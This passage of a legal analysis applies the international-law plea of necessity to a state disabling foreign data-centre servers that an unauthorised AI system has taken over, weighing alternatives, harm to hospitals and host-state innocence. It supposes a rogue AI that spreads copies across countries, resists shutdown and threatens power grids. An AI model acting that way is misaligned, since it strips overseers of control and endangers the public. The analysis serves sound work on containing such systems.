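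In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected a plea of necessity by Guinea, which had enforced its customs laws far out at sea to tax fuel sold to fishing vessels. The tribunal held that this could not be the only way to protect the revenue, however essential the revenue was. In 2020 arbitrators dismissed Madagascar's claim that police inaction had been the only way to handle a situation. They thought the claim was baseless on its face.

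In its 2004 opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice was not convinced that building it "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel. Those words suggest that a state must justify the details of its measure as well as the decision to act. A state that disables servers should expect questions about which servers it chose, what it did to them and for how long.

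This requirement concerns only the options that existed when the peril became imminent. In Lahmann's view, a state can still meet it even if updating its software a year earlier would have avoided the emergency, though the failure to update may matter when a court asks whether the state contributed to the danger.

### Least harm and a reasonable prospect of success

Arimatsu and Schmitt also take "only way" to mean that if several measures would avert the peril with roughly equal chances of success, the state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states. Those states may have nothing to do with the danger, so they should not be harmed more than necessary.

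Suppose the acting state's engineers estimate that shutting down the 400 servers has a 90% chance of working and that cutting power to the whole site has a 95% chance. Those figures are close enough that the state would have to shut down only the 400 servers. If the chances were 30% and 95%, they would no longer be roughly equal, and the power cut might satisfy the "only way" requirement, although the harm to the hospitals could still defeat the plea.

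The same reasoning should apply to how the state carries out the shutdown. If disconnecting or pausing the servers would stop the AI system, the plea does not cover erasing them, since the commentary excludes anything beyond what is strictly necessary. Erasing them would also destroy the best evidence of what the system was doing.

The second requirement is that the measure be reasonably likely to work. Arimatsu and Schmitt think demanding certainty would make the plea useless, because cyber emergencies are too complicated for a state to be certain that a measure will work. But they think a slight chance of success doesn't justify breaking an obligation to a state that may be blameless. There is no agreed threshold, so they ask what a reasonable state would do in the same or similar circumstances.

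This gives a legal adviser little guidance on a measure that has, say, a 40% chance of success. It seems reasonable to consider the measure's side effects too. A 40% chance of preventing a national blackout might justify pausing 400 servers that an AI system has taken over, but it would be a poor reason to disconnect 20 hospitals from their records.

### Offers of help from other states

If the host state is willing and able to stop the AI system in time, the acting state cannot plead necessity, even if its own technicians are better. The Tallinn Manual experts disagreed about whether a state can plead necessity when a third state with no duty to act offers lawful help, for example by decrypting systems that malware has locked. A majority thought that the endangered state must accept the help, because necessity is unavailable while any feasible lawful alternative exists. A minority thought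 that the state need only consider its own capabilities.

The majority's view fits the purpose of the plea better. On the minority's view, a government could refuse help out of pride and then break its obligations to the host state. Still, an offer has to be feasible, and that requirement should allow a state to refuse for a serious reason. If a rival power offered to send its engineers into the acting state's grid control rooms, the acting state might reasonably see that as a new danger. An ally's offer of spare electricity is easier to accept, but it would defeat the plea only if the electricity could keep essential services running.

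An ally might also offer to help with the shutdown itself, but this is not an alternative because the shutdown would still break the obligation. In Lahmann's scenario of a threatened gas pipeline, Norway lacks the code to get into the server near Moscow, but the United States has it. Lahmann argues that the United States could not plead necessity if it carried out the operation for Norway, because the plea should be open only to a state that itself faces an emergency.

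It is harder to say whether the assisting state could give Norway the code. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act. The answer therefore depends on whether necessity makes Norway's act lawful or only excuses Norway for a wrongful one. Lahmann finds good arguments on both sides but thinks the text of the Articles favours allowing the help. This matters in practice because few governments could disable particular servers abroad without assistance.

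### Whether the test is too strict

Paddeu and Waibel (2022), in *Necessity 20 Years On*, call the test "unduly strict and virtually impossible to prove". They object, among other things, that a complex crisis such as a financial crash or a pandemic requires many measures at once, and no single one of them is the only way out. But tribunals, notably in the disputes over Argentina's financial crisis, have tended to consider one measure in isolation and ask whether the state could have managed without it, and the answer is nearly always yes.

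Paddeu and Waibel also object to hindsight, because a judge who knows how a crisis ended can almost always think of something else the government might have tried. They want tribunals to consider what the state could reasonably have known when it had to decide. In a large crisis, a government may not even be able to put probabilities on its options.

The Covid-19 pandemic led other lawyers to similar doubts. Braun's *State Responsibility and Investment Protection in the Time of Pandemic* asks whether it is still realistic to read the condition as requiring a single means. Paparinskis's *The Once and Future Law of State Responsibility* (2020) suggests that state practice might gradually replace the "only way" with "reasonable means". After the disputes over Argentina's crisis, Alvarez-Jiménez's *New Approaches to the State of Necessity in Customary International Law* (2008) had already proposed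 borrowing the World Trade Organization's test of whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

Lahmann sees no sign that states are moving towards "reasonable means", and he doubts that they should, because governments could easily abuse a looser plea. He also thinks the objection about complex crises has less force in cyberspace, because a cyber incident usually has a single source that investigators can identify, at least in principle, and there are only a few ways to deal with it. He accepts that hindsight remains a problem, since a government under attack has little time to work out which measure will work best.

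The outcome of the worked example could depend on which test applies. Suppose the acting state could protect its grid by running it by hand for two days, at a cost of $500 million. The strict test would require it to do so, while a "reasonable means" test might let it disable the servers instead. The strict test seems right in this case, because otherwise the host state would have to accept a foreign operation on its territory so that another country could save money.

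An expensive option still counts as an alternative, but one that fails to protect the essential interest does not. If running the grid by hand left half the country without electricity for two days, the acting state could fairly say that it had no other way to maintain the power supply.

### A plan of escalating steps

To deal with the problem of hindsight, Lahmann argues that a state should draw up a plan before any emergency arises. The plan would move from less to more intrusive measures, with a risk assessment for each. It would start with purely defensive measures, such as disconnecting the affected parts of a network, fixing software flaws and restoring backups. If the state openly followed its plan, a court could begin by assuming that the last step was a last resort. Lahmann would give the state the benefit of the doubt even if later analysis showed that a milder measure would have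 worked.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and "graduated escalatory measures" for cases where the AI system works against the people trying to stop it. A government that adopted such a plan for practical reasons would also be building its case for necessity.

Lahmann's presumption is only a proposal, and it may be too generous. The acting state would write the plan, so it could leave out the one step likely to work. For example, a plan written with human hackers in mind might not include a call to the AI system's developer. A court should probably give more weight to a plan that the government published in outline, because other governments could have criticised it. The state should also keep a log of what it tried, when, and why it moved on to the next step.

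### From filtering traffic to cutting the power

The table applies this approach to the worked example. The sequence is an illustration and does not come from any court or treaty.

| Step | What has to fail before the state goes further |
|---|---|
| Filter traffic at the border | The AI system reaches the grid by routes that the filters miss |
| Isolate the grid's control systems | Engineers cannot cut every connection in time, or the grid cannot run without them |
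| Ask the cloud company to suspend the account | The company is unreachable, refuses, or has lost control of the servers |
| Ask the developer to revoke access | The system needs nothing that the developer controls |
| Notify the host state and ask for help | Nobody there can stop the system in time, and the government does not consent to the acting state doing so |
| Shut down the 400 servers | The system keeps running, or starts again |
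| Cut power to the whole site | Last step, and open only if the harm to others does not rule it out |

The state does not have to wait for one lawful step to fail before starting the next. With 12 hours left, it should begin the first five almost at once. Legally, it must try them, or have good evidence that they would fail, before it interferes with the servers.

Isolating the grid is likely to be the most disputed alternative. If the attack travels over a network, disconnecting the grid should stop it as surely as shutting down the foreign servers. If the attack code is already inside the grid and set to a timer, both measures may fail. The acting state therefore has to explain why shutting down the servers would work when isolating the grid would not.

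A state could plausibly argue that isolating its power grid would not prevent the harm. The AI system might be acting through thousands of devices that the power companies do not control, such as home batteries that take commands over the internet. Or the operators might need the same connections to balance supply and demand, so cutting them would cause a blackout. Either claim would be more convincing if the state had tested it in an exercise beforehand, because a government that had never tried to run its grid in isolation would find it hard to prove that it could not.

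The request to the cloud company is easy to overlook because the host state's answer focuses on its own three-day procedure for an official shutdown order. A company may well be able to suspend a customer's account under its terms of service without such an order, and a voluntary suspension breaks no obligation between states. If a phone call could get the 400 servers switched off within an hour, the plea would fail, however slow the host government was.

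The company might have understandable reasons to refuse. The caller could be an impostor, the evidence might be secret, and the customer might sue. The acting state should try to remove these obstacles, for instance by asking the host state's cyber emergency team to vouch for it or by promising to cover the company's losses. The expense would not excuse the state from making that offer. If the company also had an office in the acting state, the government might be able to order a suspension there, although the host state could object that the order extended into its territory.

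The developer can help directly only if the AI system still depends on something the developer controls, such as a login or an online service. A complete copy of the model running on rented servers may need neither. In the incidents of 2026, the developers could still end the test runs, so a state in danger would have had an obvious alternative to disabling the servers. Even a developer that cannot switch the system off may know how it tends to react to interruption, which would help the state estimate whether a shutdown would work. If the developer is in the acting state, that state could hardly justify failing to contact it.

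If all this fails and the state shuts down the 400 servers, it should check whether the shutdown worked before doing anything more. If it did, the state could not also cut the power as insurance. The hardest case is one where a failed first attempt would warn the AI system and ruin the second. The state might then argue for cutting the power first, but it would need evidence of how this system reacts. Otherwise any government could skip the milder option by saying that it might not work.

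### Asking a host state that needs three days

Lahmann would normally require a state to notify the host before taking intrusive measures, unless there are strong indications that asking for help would be futile or even counterproductive. He cites a non-binding 2021 recommendation by a UN group of governmental experts that an affected state notify the state from which the harmful activity comes. Under the recommendation, the notified state should acknowledge the message, which does not imply agreement with it, and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether anyone has broken international law.

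The host state's answer makes it useless to request an official shutdown order, but further contact with its government could still help. The government could telephone the cloud company and confirm that the danger was real. It might have emergency powers that the official who answered had not considered, or it might consent to a shutdown by the acting state. It could also help identify which servers the hospitals use, so that the acting state did not disable them by mistake.

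The acting state should therefore ask a second, narrower question: can anyone in the host state stop these 400 servers within the next ten hours, and if not, will the government let the acting state do it? A refusal would show that this alternative had failed. Silence would be weaker evidence, especially if the message went to an office that was closed for the night.

If the host state were helping the attackers, a warning might lead them to strike sooner, and the exception for counterproductive requests would apply. But a government that has only described its own slow procedure has given no such reason for distrust.

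A direct line between governments could save time. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel would help if the person who answered could quickly get a data centre to act. It would not by itself shorten a three-day legal procedure, and it would help little if the servers were in a third country. But if the acting state had a channel to the host state and did not use it, a court would probably count that against the acting state.

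### Copies in several countries

So far the example has assumed that stopping the 400 servers would stop the blackout. If copies of the AI system are running elsewhere, disabling one site may achieve nothing. Lahmann's reply to the critics is then much weaker, because the danger no longer has a single source. The acting state is in much the same position as a government in a financial crisis, which needs several measures at once and cannot show that any one of them is enough.

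Suppose copies of the system are running on 400 servers in each of three countries. Two of the host governments shut theirs down within a few hours, but the third needs three days. Disabling the third country's servers would complete an otherwise working response, and the acting state would have about as good a case against that country as it had against the host in the original example.

If all three governments are too slow, the acting state must satisfy Article 25 separately for each of them, because it would be breaking an obligation to each. If the acting state can reach only one of the sites, and the copies at the other two could still cause the blackout, shutting down that site would not protect the grid, so the plea should fail even though the AI system is just as dangerous.

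Measures that buy time are an important exception. For example, losing a third of its servers might delay the system's attack by a day, during which engineers could isolate the grid. The shutdown would not end the danger by itself, but it would be an essential part of a plan that did. A tribunal that looked only at the shutdown would reject the plea, while one that followed Paddeu and Waibel and looked at the whole plan could accept it. The second approach makes more sense here, provided the state can show how the parts of the plan fit together. Otherwise, a state could excuse almost any operation as buying time.

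If every copy has to be stopped, the chance of success falls quickly as the number of sites grows. If each shutdown independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 73% with three sites, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. The true figures could be lower, because the first shutdown might alert the other copies and any surviving copy might make new ones.

A government would also need to find out who, if anyone, was directing the copies. In *Infinite Potential*, the American research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. The alternatives to disabling the servers may depend on this information, although the plea of necessity does not require it. If a government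 controls the AI agents, the acting state can demand that it stop them and may be able to take countermeasures, but if nobody controls them, there is no one to receive such a demand.

### Measures that would reach every copy

A state that could not deal with the copies one by one might consider acting everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. They are high-altitude nuclear explosions to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would either compete with the rogue system for computing power or remove it. The paper concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable against an AI system that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or probably will.

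The nuclear explosions might not damage computers inside buildings, and covering even a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for an attack. The internet has no central switch, and people could not physically disconnect all of it quickly enough to help. Shutting down most of it might slow the AI system's spread but would not remove existing copies, which people would then have to hunt for without the internet. The specialised AI tools are still speculative and could themselves get out of control.

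Given these findings, a plea of necessity for a global measure would probably fail the "only way" requirement before a court weighed the harm. A measure that is unlikely to succeed is not a way to protect the essential interest, so it cannot be the only way. A global measure would also do enormous damage to states that had no part in the emergency.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, the recommended response is to invest immediately in resilience to give the AI system fewer ways to do harm. A state could not rely on Article 25 in that situation, because no operation against foreign servers would avert the peril. It could still protect its own grid without breaching any obligation.

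Vermeer thinks that if the authorities can identify specific targets, local options such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be preferable to a nuclear pulse. That is an easy standard to meet, and the paper deliberately leaves local measures out of its analysis, so it is not evidence that they would work. The paper does recommend that governments coordinate and plan before a crisis, which would give an endangered state more cooperative routes to try.

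## Harm to the essential interests of others

Even if cutting power to the whole data centre were the only way to prevent the blackout, the plea could still fail because of the harm to the site's other users. Under Article 25, the act must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the state or states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. In the worked example, this condition mainly protects the host state, whose hospitals and payment system would go offline along with the AI system. The law is unsettled on whether a large enough danger can outweigh such serious harm.

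### A ceiling or a weighing

Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that the plea fails if the act seriously harms another state's essential interests, even if the danger to the acting state is far greater. If the harm is less than serious, they think the acting state's interest clearly outweighs the other state's, because only a state facing grave peril to an essential interest can plead necessity. When it is unclear whether the harm is serious, they would decide against the acting state, since a state that pleads necessity is exempting itself from the law.

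According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the interest that the acting state relies on "must outweigh all other considerations" on "a reasonable assessment of the competing interests", not only from that state's point of view. If this weighing is the whole test, a sufficiently large danger could justify serious harm to a blameless country.

The text of Article 25 fits a ceiling better than a weighing, because it limits how badly the act may harm others and does not mention the size of the danger averted. When the Commission wanted a comparison, it wrote one into the text, as in Article 24, which rules out a plea of distress if the act is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". However, the commentary introduces the weighing with "in other words", so the Commission apparently saw no conflict between the two versions.

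The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In its Danube dam judgment, it listed this condition among those that reflect customary law but did not need to apply it. To support weighing interests, the Commission's commentary cites the passage in which the Court left the condition unapplied.

Weighing can be the stricter test. Suppose a power cut disrupted 5,000 small businesses, none of them essential to the host state. Their losses might not count at all under the ceiling, but a court that weighed "all other considerations" would add them up. Both tests could also apply together. Arimatsu and Schmitt think that a state must at least make the reasonable assessment that the commentary describes, so an act would have to stay below the ceiling and also be worth the harm it does. The second requirement would rarely decide a case, because a state that has met the plea's earlier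 conditions is already protecting an essential interest from a grave peril.

### Sloane's objection to comparing interests

Sloane argues that Article 25 introduced the comparison of states' interests. Under the classical plea, a state's survival took precedence over any injury it did to others, and he finds no comparison of interests in the older incidents that the Commission cited. The Ottoman Empire lost the Russian Indemnity case because its existence was not at stake. Sloane thinks it would probably have had a sound defence under Article 25, because its economic health was plausibly an essential interest and a delay in receiving interest payments could hardly have done Russia serious harm.

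Sloane sees a close resemblance to the "choice of evils" defence in national criminal law, which allows a person to do a lesser wrong to prevent a greater one, such as breaking into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. He does not accuse the Commission of copying the defence deliberately. The drafting records show little sign of this, and Roberto Ago had warned that it was "a dubious undertaking" to transfer principles from relations between individuals to relations between states.

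A criminal court can apply the defence of necessity because its society broadly agrees on which interests matter most, such as life over property, and its laws reflect that ranking. Sloane doubts that states agree enough on such a ranking to compare their essential interests, and he expects that protecting one state's interest will often damage another's. He also calls it "quixotic" to imagine a government deciding that it must break the law to protect an essential interest and then holding back because of the harm to another country.

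His history is slightly oversimplified. Grotius denied the plea to anyone who would take from an owner in equal need, which requires some comparison of their needs. His practical objection is strong against weighing interests but weaker against a ceiling on harm. A court applying the ceiling would only have to decide whether the harm to one country's hospitals was serious, without ranking it against another country's need for electricity. That judgment is still difficult, but it is a familiar one.

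### What makes a data centre essential

A data centre building is usually just commercial property, and it matters because of the services that run there. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that, similarly, vaccines arriving through a port during a pandemic may be essential even if the port is not. The data centre itself might qualify as an essential interest if it were the host state's only large one and no other site could take over its work.

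Healthcare is an essential interest of every state, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt, and the Netherlands has named the banking system as one. But harm to part of a country's healthcare is not necessarily serious harm to the whole. Taking away the records of 20 hospitals would disrupt medical care nationwide if the host state has 25 hospitals, but only locally if it has 2,000, although patients could still die. Similarly, a payment system with three million users is much more important in a country of four million people than in one of 80 million, especially if people in the smaller country have few other ways to pay.

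Cloud services also cross borders, which exposes a gap in Article 25. Suppose five of the 20 hospitals are in a neighbouring country. The acting state owes the host the duty to respect its sovereignty, so harm to the neighbour does not obviously count. The neighbour could argue that the power cut violated its own sovereignty by making systems on its territory stop working, and that the acting state must therefore satisfy Article 25 towards it as well. Otherwise the neighbour would have to show that the harm was widespread enough to affect the international community as a whole.

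A host state might go further and claim that its AI computing capacity is an essential interest, whatever runs on it. Some strategists already think in these terms. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that treats AI agents as an instrument of national power and compares them to combat aircraft.

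A standard cabinet holds four AI servers, each with eight graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing. If the servers in the worked example are of this type, the 400 contain 3,200 processors. That is less than 1% of the capacity of Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, which has the equivalent of about 471,000. All 10,000 servers would contain 80,000 processors, which could be most of the AI capacity of a small country.

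Even so, a brief shutdown would do little damage to that capacity. A country that loses a day of computing can resume its work the next day, whereas replacing destroyed hardware might take years. Fear of falling behind in AI is also a poor ground for pleading necessity, so it would be odd if a brief loss of AI capacity could defeat the plea. The host's claim is weakest for the 400 servers, which are running a system that nobody authorised.

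### What happened when Amazon's Gulf data centres failed

The war with Iran provides the best recent evidence of what happens when large commercial data centres suddenly stop. On 1 March 2026, a strike started a fire at an Amazon site in the United Arab Emirates. Fintech News reported that the authorities then had to cut power to a cluster of Amazon's data centres, and that Amazon expected restoration to take at least a day. According to EnterpriseAM, the backup generators lost power too. This is close to the power cut in the worked example, because a state cutting the power to stop an AI system would also have to disable the generators that protect the hospitals.

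About 60 Amazon cloud services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Fortune (2026) reported that the failures affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists two large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD, among the institutions with disrupted services or call centres. The ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational by Tuesday, two days after the fire, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

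Other customers lost much more. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once and damaged one in Bahrain, so the usual backup plans failed. Customers were responsible for keeping copies further away. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline six months later and that Amazon could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

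The same attack disrupted one company for about two days, while others permanently lost some of their data. Much of the difference came from how well each customer had prepared, which an attacker would find hard to see.

The long-term losses are a poor guide to the worked example because the strikes damaged buildings and the water used to fight fires damaged equipment. A remote power cut would probably leave most hardware intact, although an abrupt loss of power can corrupt data. The first two days are a better guide, and they suggest that a power cut could disrupt banks and payments across a country for a day or more without stopping its economy.

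The published lists of affected services contain little information about hospitals. Arimatsu and Schmitt mention that the WannaCry ransomware disrupted medical care in the United Kingdom in 2017, so the danger to patients is real. However, WannaCry attacked many organisations' own computers, not one shared site. Ordinary outages can also spread beyond the company where they begin. After a disruption at US banks in November 2026, *Days after Microsoft outage, US banks hit by new technical disruption* (Ibrahim, 2026) described renewed questions about how heavily financial services rely on interconnected cloud networks.

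### The two readings applied to the data centre

The results in the table are inferences from the two readings, on the assumption that the acting state has met every other condition of Article 25.

| Measure and effects | As a ceiling | As a weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down 400 servers that run only the AI system | Passes | Passes |
| Cut power to the site, but the hospitals and the payment system switch to working backups | Probably passes | Passes |
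| Cut power to the site, and the 20 hospitals lose their records for a day or more | Fails if this seriously harms the host's healthcare | Depends on how the blackout compares with the harm to the host |
| The same power cut, to stop blackouts in 30 countries | Fails if this seriously harms the host's healthcare | Probably passes |

Shutting down the 400 servers is easy to defend on either reading. The main risk is that another service depends on them without the acting state knowing, for example if one of the servers also handled logins for a hospital. The state would then have to find out how many patients the shutdown affected and for how long.

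The power cut is much harder to justify. Doctors can work from paper for a while, but without records they may not know a patient's allergies or current medicines. If most of the host state's hospitals go without records for a day, the harm is probably serious, and the plea fails under the ceiling. Arimatsu and Schmitt's rule on doubt makes failure more likely, because the acting state would lose a close case.

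If the two states' interests were weighed against each other, the acting state could reply that a national blackout would endanger far more patients than the power cut. That might well be true, but the argument favours populous countries. A state of 80 million people will almost always have more hospitals at risk than a host state of four million. If the number of people at risk decided the matter, small states would regularly have to suffer harm to protect large ones, which is one of the abuses Article 25 was meant to prevent.

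### A threat to many countries

The ceiling is harder to defend when the stakes are much higher. Suppose the AI system is about to black out 30 countries, and only a power cut at the site can stop it. Experts expect 20,000 deaths from the blackouts and about ten in the host state's hospitals from the power cut. The acting state has a very strong case if the two harms are weighed against each other, but under the ceiling its plea fails if the harm to the host's healthcare is serious. Article 25 makes no exception for acts that protect an interest of the international community, as this one does.

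Most people would want the acting state to cut the power. A defender of the ceiling can agree, because losing the plea does not oblige the state to accept 20,000 deaths. The acting state would, however, remain responsible to the host state for the harm it chose to cause. A government in that position would probably act anyway, and few other governments would condemn it.

This defence is reasonable but incomplete. A government that takes legal advice seriously might hesitate for hours if its lawyers said the power cut would be unlawful. Allies that helped could also share responsibility for a wrongful act. A rule that condemns what nearly every government would want done is also likely to lose respect.

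The limit on harm to the host may be less rigid if the host is one of the 30 threatened countries. Its hospitals would lose electricity within 12 hours if nobody acted. Losing their records for a day would leave them better off than the blackout would, so it is hard to see how disabling the servers would, on balance, impair the host's interest in healthcare. No court has decided whether to measure the harm against conditions before the emergency or against what would have happened without the act. The second seems more sensible, but it encourages a foreign government to decide what is good for the host. If the host's government refuses consent even though its own grid is in danger, a court should ask why. Its hospitals might, for example, have generators that would keep them running through a blackout but no other copy of their records.

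If the threat is to one country, the limit on harm to other states is better read as absolute, because that reading follows the text and protects states that have no part in the emergency. If the threat is to dozens of countries, weighing that harm against the threat gives a more acceptable result, but leaving the decision to whichever state is able to act would be risky. States could agree beforehand on how many governments must confirm such a threat before anyone may disable servers that another country's hospitals rely on.

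### Judging effects from outside

The acting state has to predict what will happen inside a foreign data centre that it may never have studied. The centre's operator can tell which customers use which servers, but it may not know what they use them for. For example, it might know that a hospital group rents 50 servers without knowing whether they support intensive care or staff payroll. The acting state should therefore try to contact the hospitals themselves, if possible through the host state's health ministry.

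If nobody answers, public information can help. Purchasing records may show which cloud company a hospital uses, and internet address records can show which websites run from the site. The acting state could learn more by breaking into the operator's systems to read its customer list, but that would be another violation under the French view of sovereignty.

Some important customers may be secret. Fortune noted that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud. If the host state's armed forces used the data centre, a power cut could disable part of the country's defences without warning, and the host state might reasonably think that a military attack had begun.

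The acting state should also be careful about assuming that backups will work. If each of the 20 hospitals had a 95% chance of switching to another site, and failures were independent, the chance that all 20 would switch is about 36%. But hospitals often buy the same software from the same supplier, so their failures may be linked. The Gulf strikes showed that a sensible backup plan can fail when two sites stop together, so the acting state should check that the hospitals' backup site does not depend on the same power supply or network as their main site.

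The acting state could also reduce the harm. An hour's warning would let hospitals that rely on the data centre print lists of patients' medicines and postpone operations. If the data centre has separate halls, cutting power only to the hall with the 400 servers that host the AI system might spare the hospitals altogether. The state could first pause a few servers to see whether any public service failed, unless this would alert the AI system. It should also have engineers ready to help restore power, and decide beforehand what would lead them to restore it early.

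The acting state should record what it learned and what it could not find out. If it cannot find out whether the hospitals have working backups, it should plan as if they have none.

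## Acting against a host state that has done nothing wrong

The acting state may not cause serious harm, but it may cause lesser harm, even to a country that has done nothing wrong. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, which Schaller quotes in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, the plea of necessity does not depend on "the prior conduct of the injured State". The acting state therefore doesn't have to prove who is behind the AI system, or that the host state neglected a duty.

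Countermeasures require a breach and evidence of who committed it. The Czech Republic accepts that a state taking countermeasures may keep its evidence secret, but says that the state must establish with sufficient certainty which state was responsible. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state may itself commit a wrongful act. A state that pleads necessity avoids the risk of blaming the wrong government, but it must still prove the danger.

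### Why an innocent country might have to bear the cost

Arimatsu and Schmitt describe the plea as allowing some unlawful acts to minimise overall harm to the international community. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024), give the example of someone who burns down a private house to stop a fire from reaching a town. Most people would think the burning permissible even though the owner has done nothing wrong.

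Shutting down 400 servers is much less drastic than burning a house. The servers are running a system that nobody authorised, and the operator may be able to restart them. The plea applies only while the danger lasts, and the host may receive compensation. If a brief intrusion can prevent a national blackout, it seems unreasonable for the host's innocence alone to rule it out.

The case against such action starts from the equality of states. No government has authority over another, and the acting state would be deciding which computers may run in another country. Even a harmless shutdown takes that decision away from the host. In 1992 Brazil objected that accepting countermeasures "meant denying the equality of States and actually heightened their inequality". The objection applies with more force to necessity, because countermeasures at least require the target state to have done something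 wrong. Lahmann recounts that scholars raised a similar objection while the Commission was drafting the Articles on State Responsibility, because they thought such an exceptional plea would favour powerful states.

Sovereign equality alone cannot settle the matter, because the acting state is also sovereign and the danger to its people comes from the host's territory. The complaint about power is harder to answer, but it would be somewhat less serious if weaker states could lawfully get help.

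### Four kinds of host

Whether the host is innocent depends partly on the duty of due diligence. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state must take "all measures that are feasible in the circumstances" to end cyber operations from its territory that affect other states' rights and seriously harm those states. Israel denies that this duty binds states in cyberspace. Germany accepts it, relying on the International Court of Justice's first case, under which a state must not "knowingly" let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that most governments with a firm position agree with Germany.

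The table applies that duty and Article 25 to four kinds of host, assuming that the acting state meets the plea's other conditions.

| Host state | Has it breached a duty? | Does the plea survive? | Does another basis fit better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know about the AI system | No | Only if a warning would be useless or make things worse | Consent, if there is time to ask |
| Knows but cannot act in time | Probably not | Yes | Only consent |
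| Is willing and able to act in time | No | No | The host can act itself, or consent |
| Could act but refuses | Yes, if due diligence is binding | Yes | Possibly countermeasures |

A host that does not know about the AI system has the most reason to complain about a shutdown, because it had no chance to stop the system or protect its hospitals. If 12 hours remain before the blackout, the acting state should normally tell the host, which then becomes one of the other three kinds. If the acting state discovers the danger only 20 minutes before the blackout, the host may be unable to do anything useful, and the plea could succeed.

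The host in the worked example knows about the danger but says it cannot act in time. Arimatsu and Schmitt discuss a similar case, in which a private group attacks from a country whose government cannot stop it. That government has breached no duty, so countermeasures are unavailable and necessity may be the only basis for acting.

The three-day procedure makes the host's innocence less certain. Under Article 3 of the Articles, a state's own law does not determine whether its conduct is internationally wrongful, so the host could not establish its innocence just by citing its shutdown statute. If its ministers had emergency powers and chose not to use them, the host would look more like one that refuses. The acting state does not have to resolve this question before pleading necessity, which is a considerable advantage when it has only 12 hours.

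Arimatsu and Schmitt also note that a host unable to stop an attack has no duty to accept help from the victim or anyone else. The host could therefore lawfully refuse to let foreign engineers shut down the servers, but its refusal would not defeat the plea. This is probably the hardest result for a defender of necessity to accept, because the host is blameless and openly opposed to the operation.

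Where the host is willing and able to act, the argument from equality is clearly stronger, since the host can prevent the same harm without any intrusion. But its promise has to be realistic. If it promises to stop the system within eight hours and fails, four hours remain and it counts as a host that cannot act in time. The acting state may prepare for that failure, but should not enter the host's computers early to have access ready. Under the French view of sovereignty, that entry would already be a breach, and it would not yet be the only way to prevent the blackout.

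A host that could act but refuses is the most exposed to countermeasures. To take them, the acting state would not have to show that an essential interest was at stake or that it had no other way to protect that interest. However, a state cannot take countermeasures in anticipation of a breach, and the host's duty arises only once a harmful operation is under way or, perhaps, once someone has taken material steps towards it. The duty has probably arisen if the AI system has already planted code in the grid's computers, but this is less clear if the system has only been collecting passwords.

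A countermeasure must also be roughly equivalent to the injury, even if a response of that size would not stop the attack. The step needed to end the danger might therefore be disproportionate, so the acting state would be wise to argue necessity as well. The host's refusal would help to show that cooperation had failed.

Schaller points out that a measure can be a lawful countermeasure against one state and still violate the rights of another. The host's refusal would therefore not justify the damage to a neighbouring country whose hospitals also lost their records, and the acting state would still need to plead necessity for that damage.

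### Justification or excuse

Lawyers disagree about whether a successful plea of necessity justifies the original breach or only excuses it. A justification makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, while an excuse leaves the act unlawful but shields whoever did it from the legal consequences, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Law's *Justification and Excuse in International Law* (2018), which announces a book by Federica Paddeu. Vidmar, in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, quotes Kent Greenawalt's contrast between "warranted action" and "unwarranted action for which the actor is not to blame".

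The difference affects anyone who helps. Jackson and Paddeu borrow two examples from the criminal-law scholar Douglas Husak. Someone who helps another person fight off an unlawful attack has a defence, because the person they help is acting lawfully. A sane person who helps an insane person attack an innocent victim has no defence, because insanity excuses only the insane person.

Paddeu treats necessity as a justification. She observes that states invoking it "maintain that their conduct was lawful" rather than ask others to excuse an unlawful act. People may still find the act undesirable, but she regards this as a moral or political judgment that does not affect whether the act is lawful.

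Helmut Aust, whose argument Lahmann finds persuasive, would divide the six grounds for precluding wrongfulness into justifications and excuses. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures would be justifications because they involve something the affected state has done, while force majeure, distress and necessity, which do not, would be excuses. Self-defence and countermeasures also help to uphold the law against a state that has broken it, whereas necessity responds to an outside event. France, the United Kingdom and Japan were among the states that favoured a division of this kind during the drafting.

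The Commission deliberately kept all six grounds together. James Crawford defended this, arguing that a clear case of necessity might be more convincing than a marginal case of self-defence. Critics replied that he confused the facts of a particular case with the principle behind each defence. They seem right, since weak evidence of self-defence does not show that self-defence and necessity have the same legal effect.

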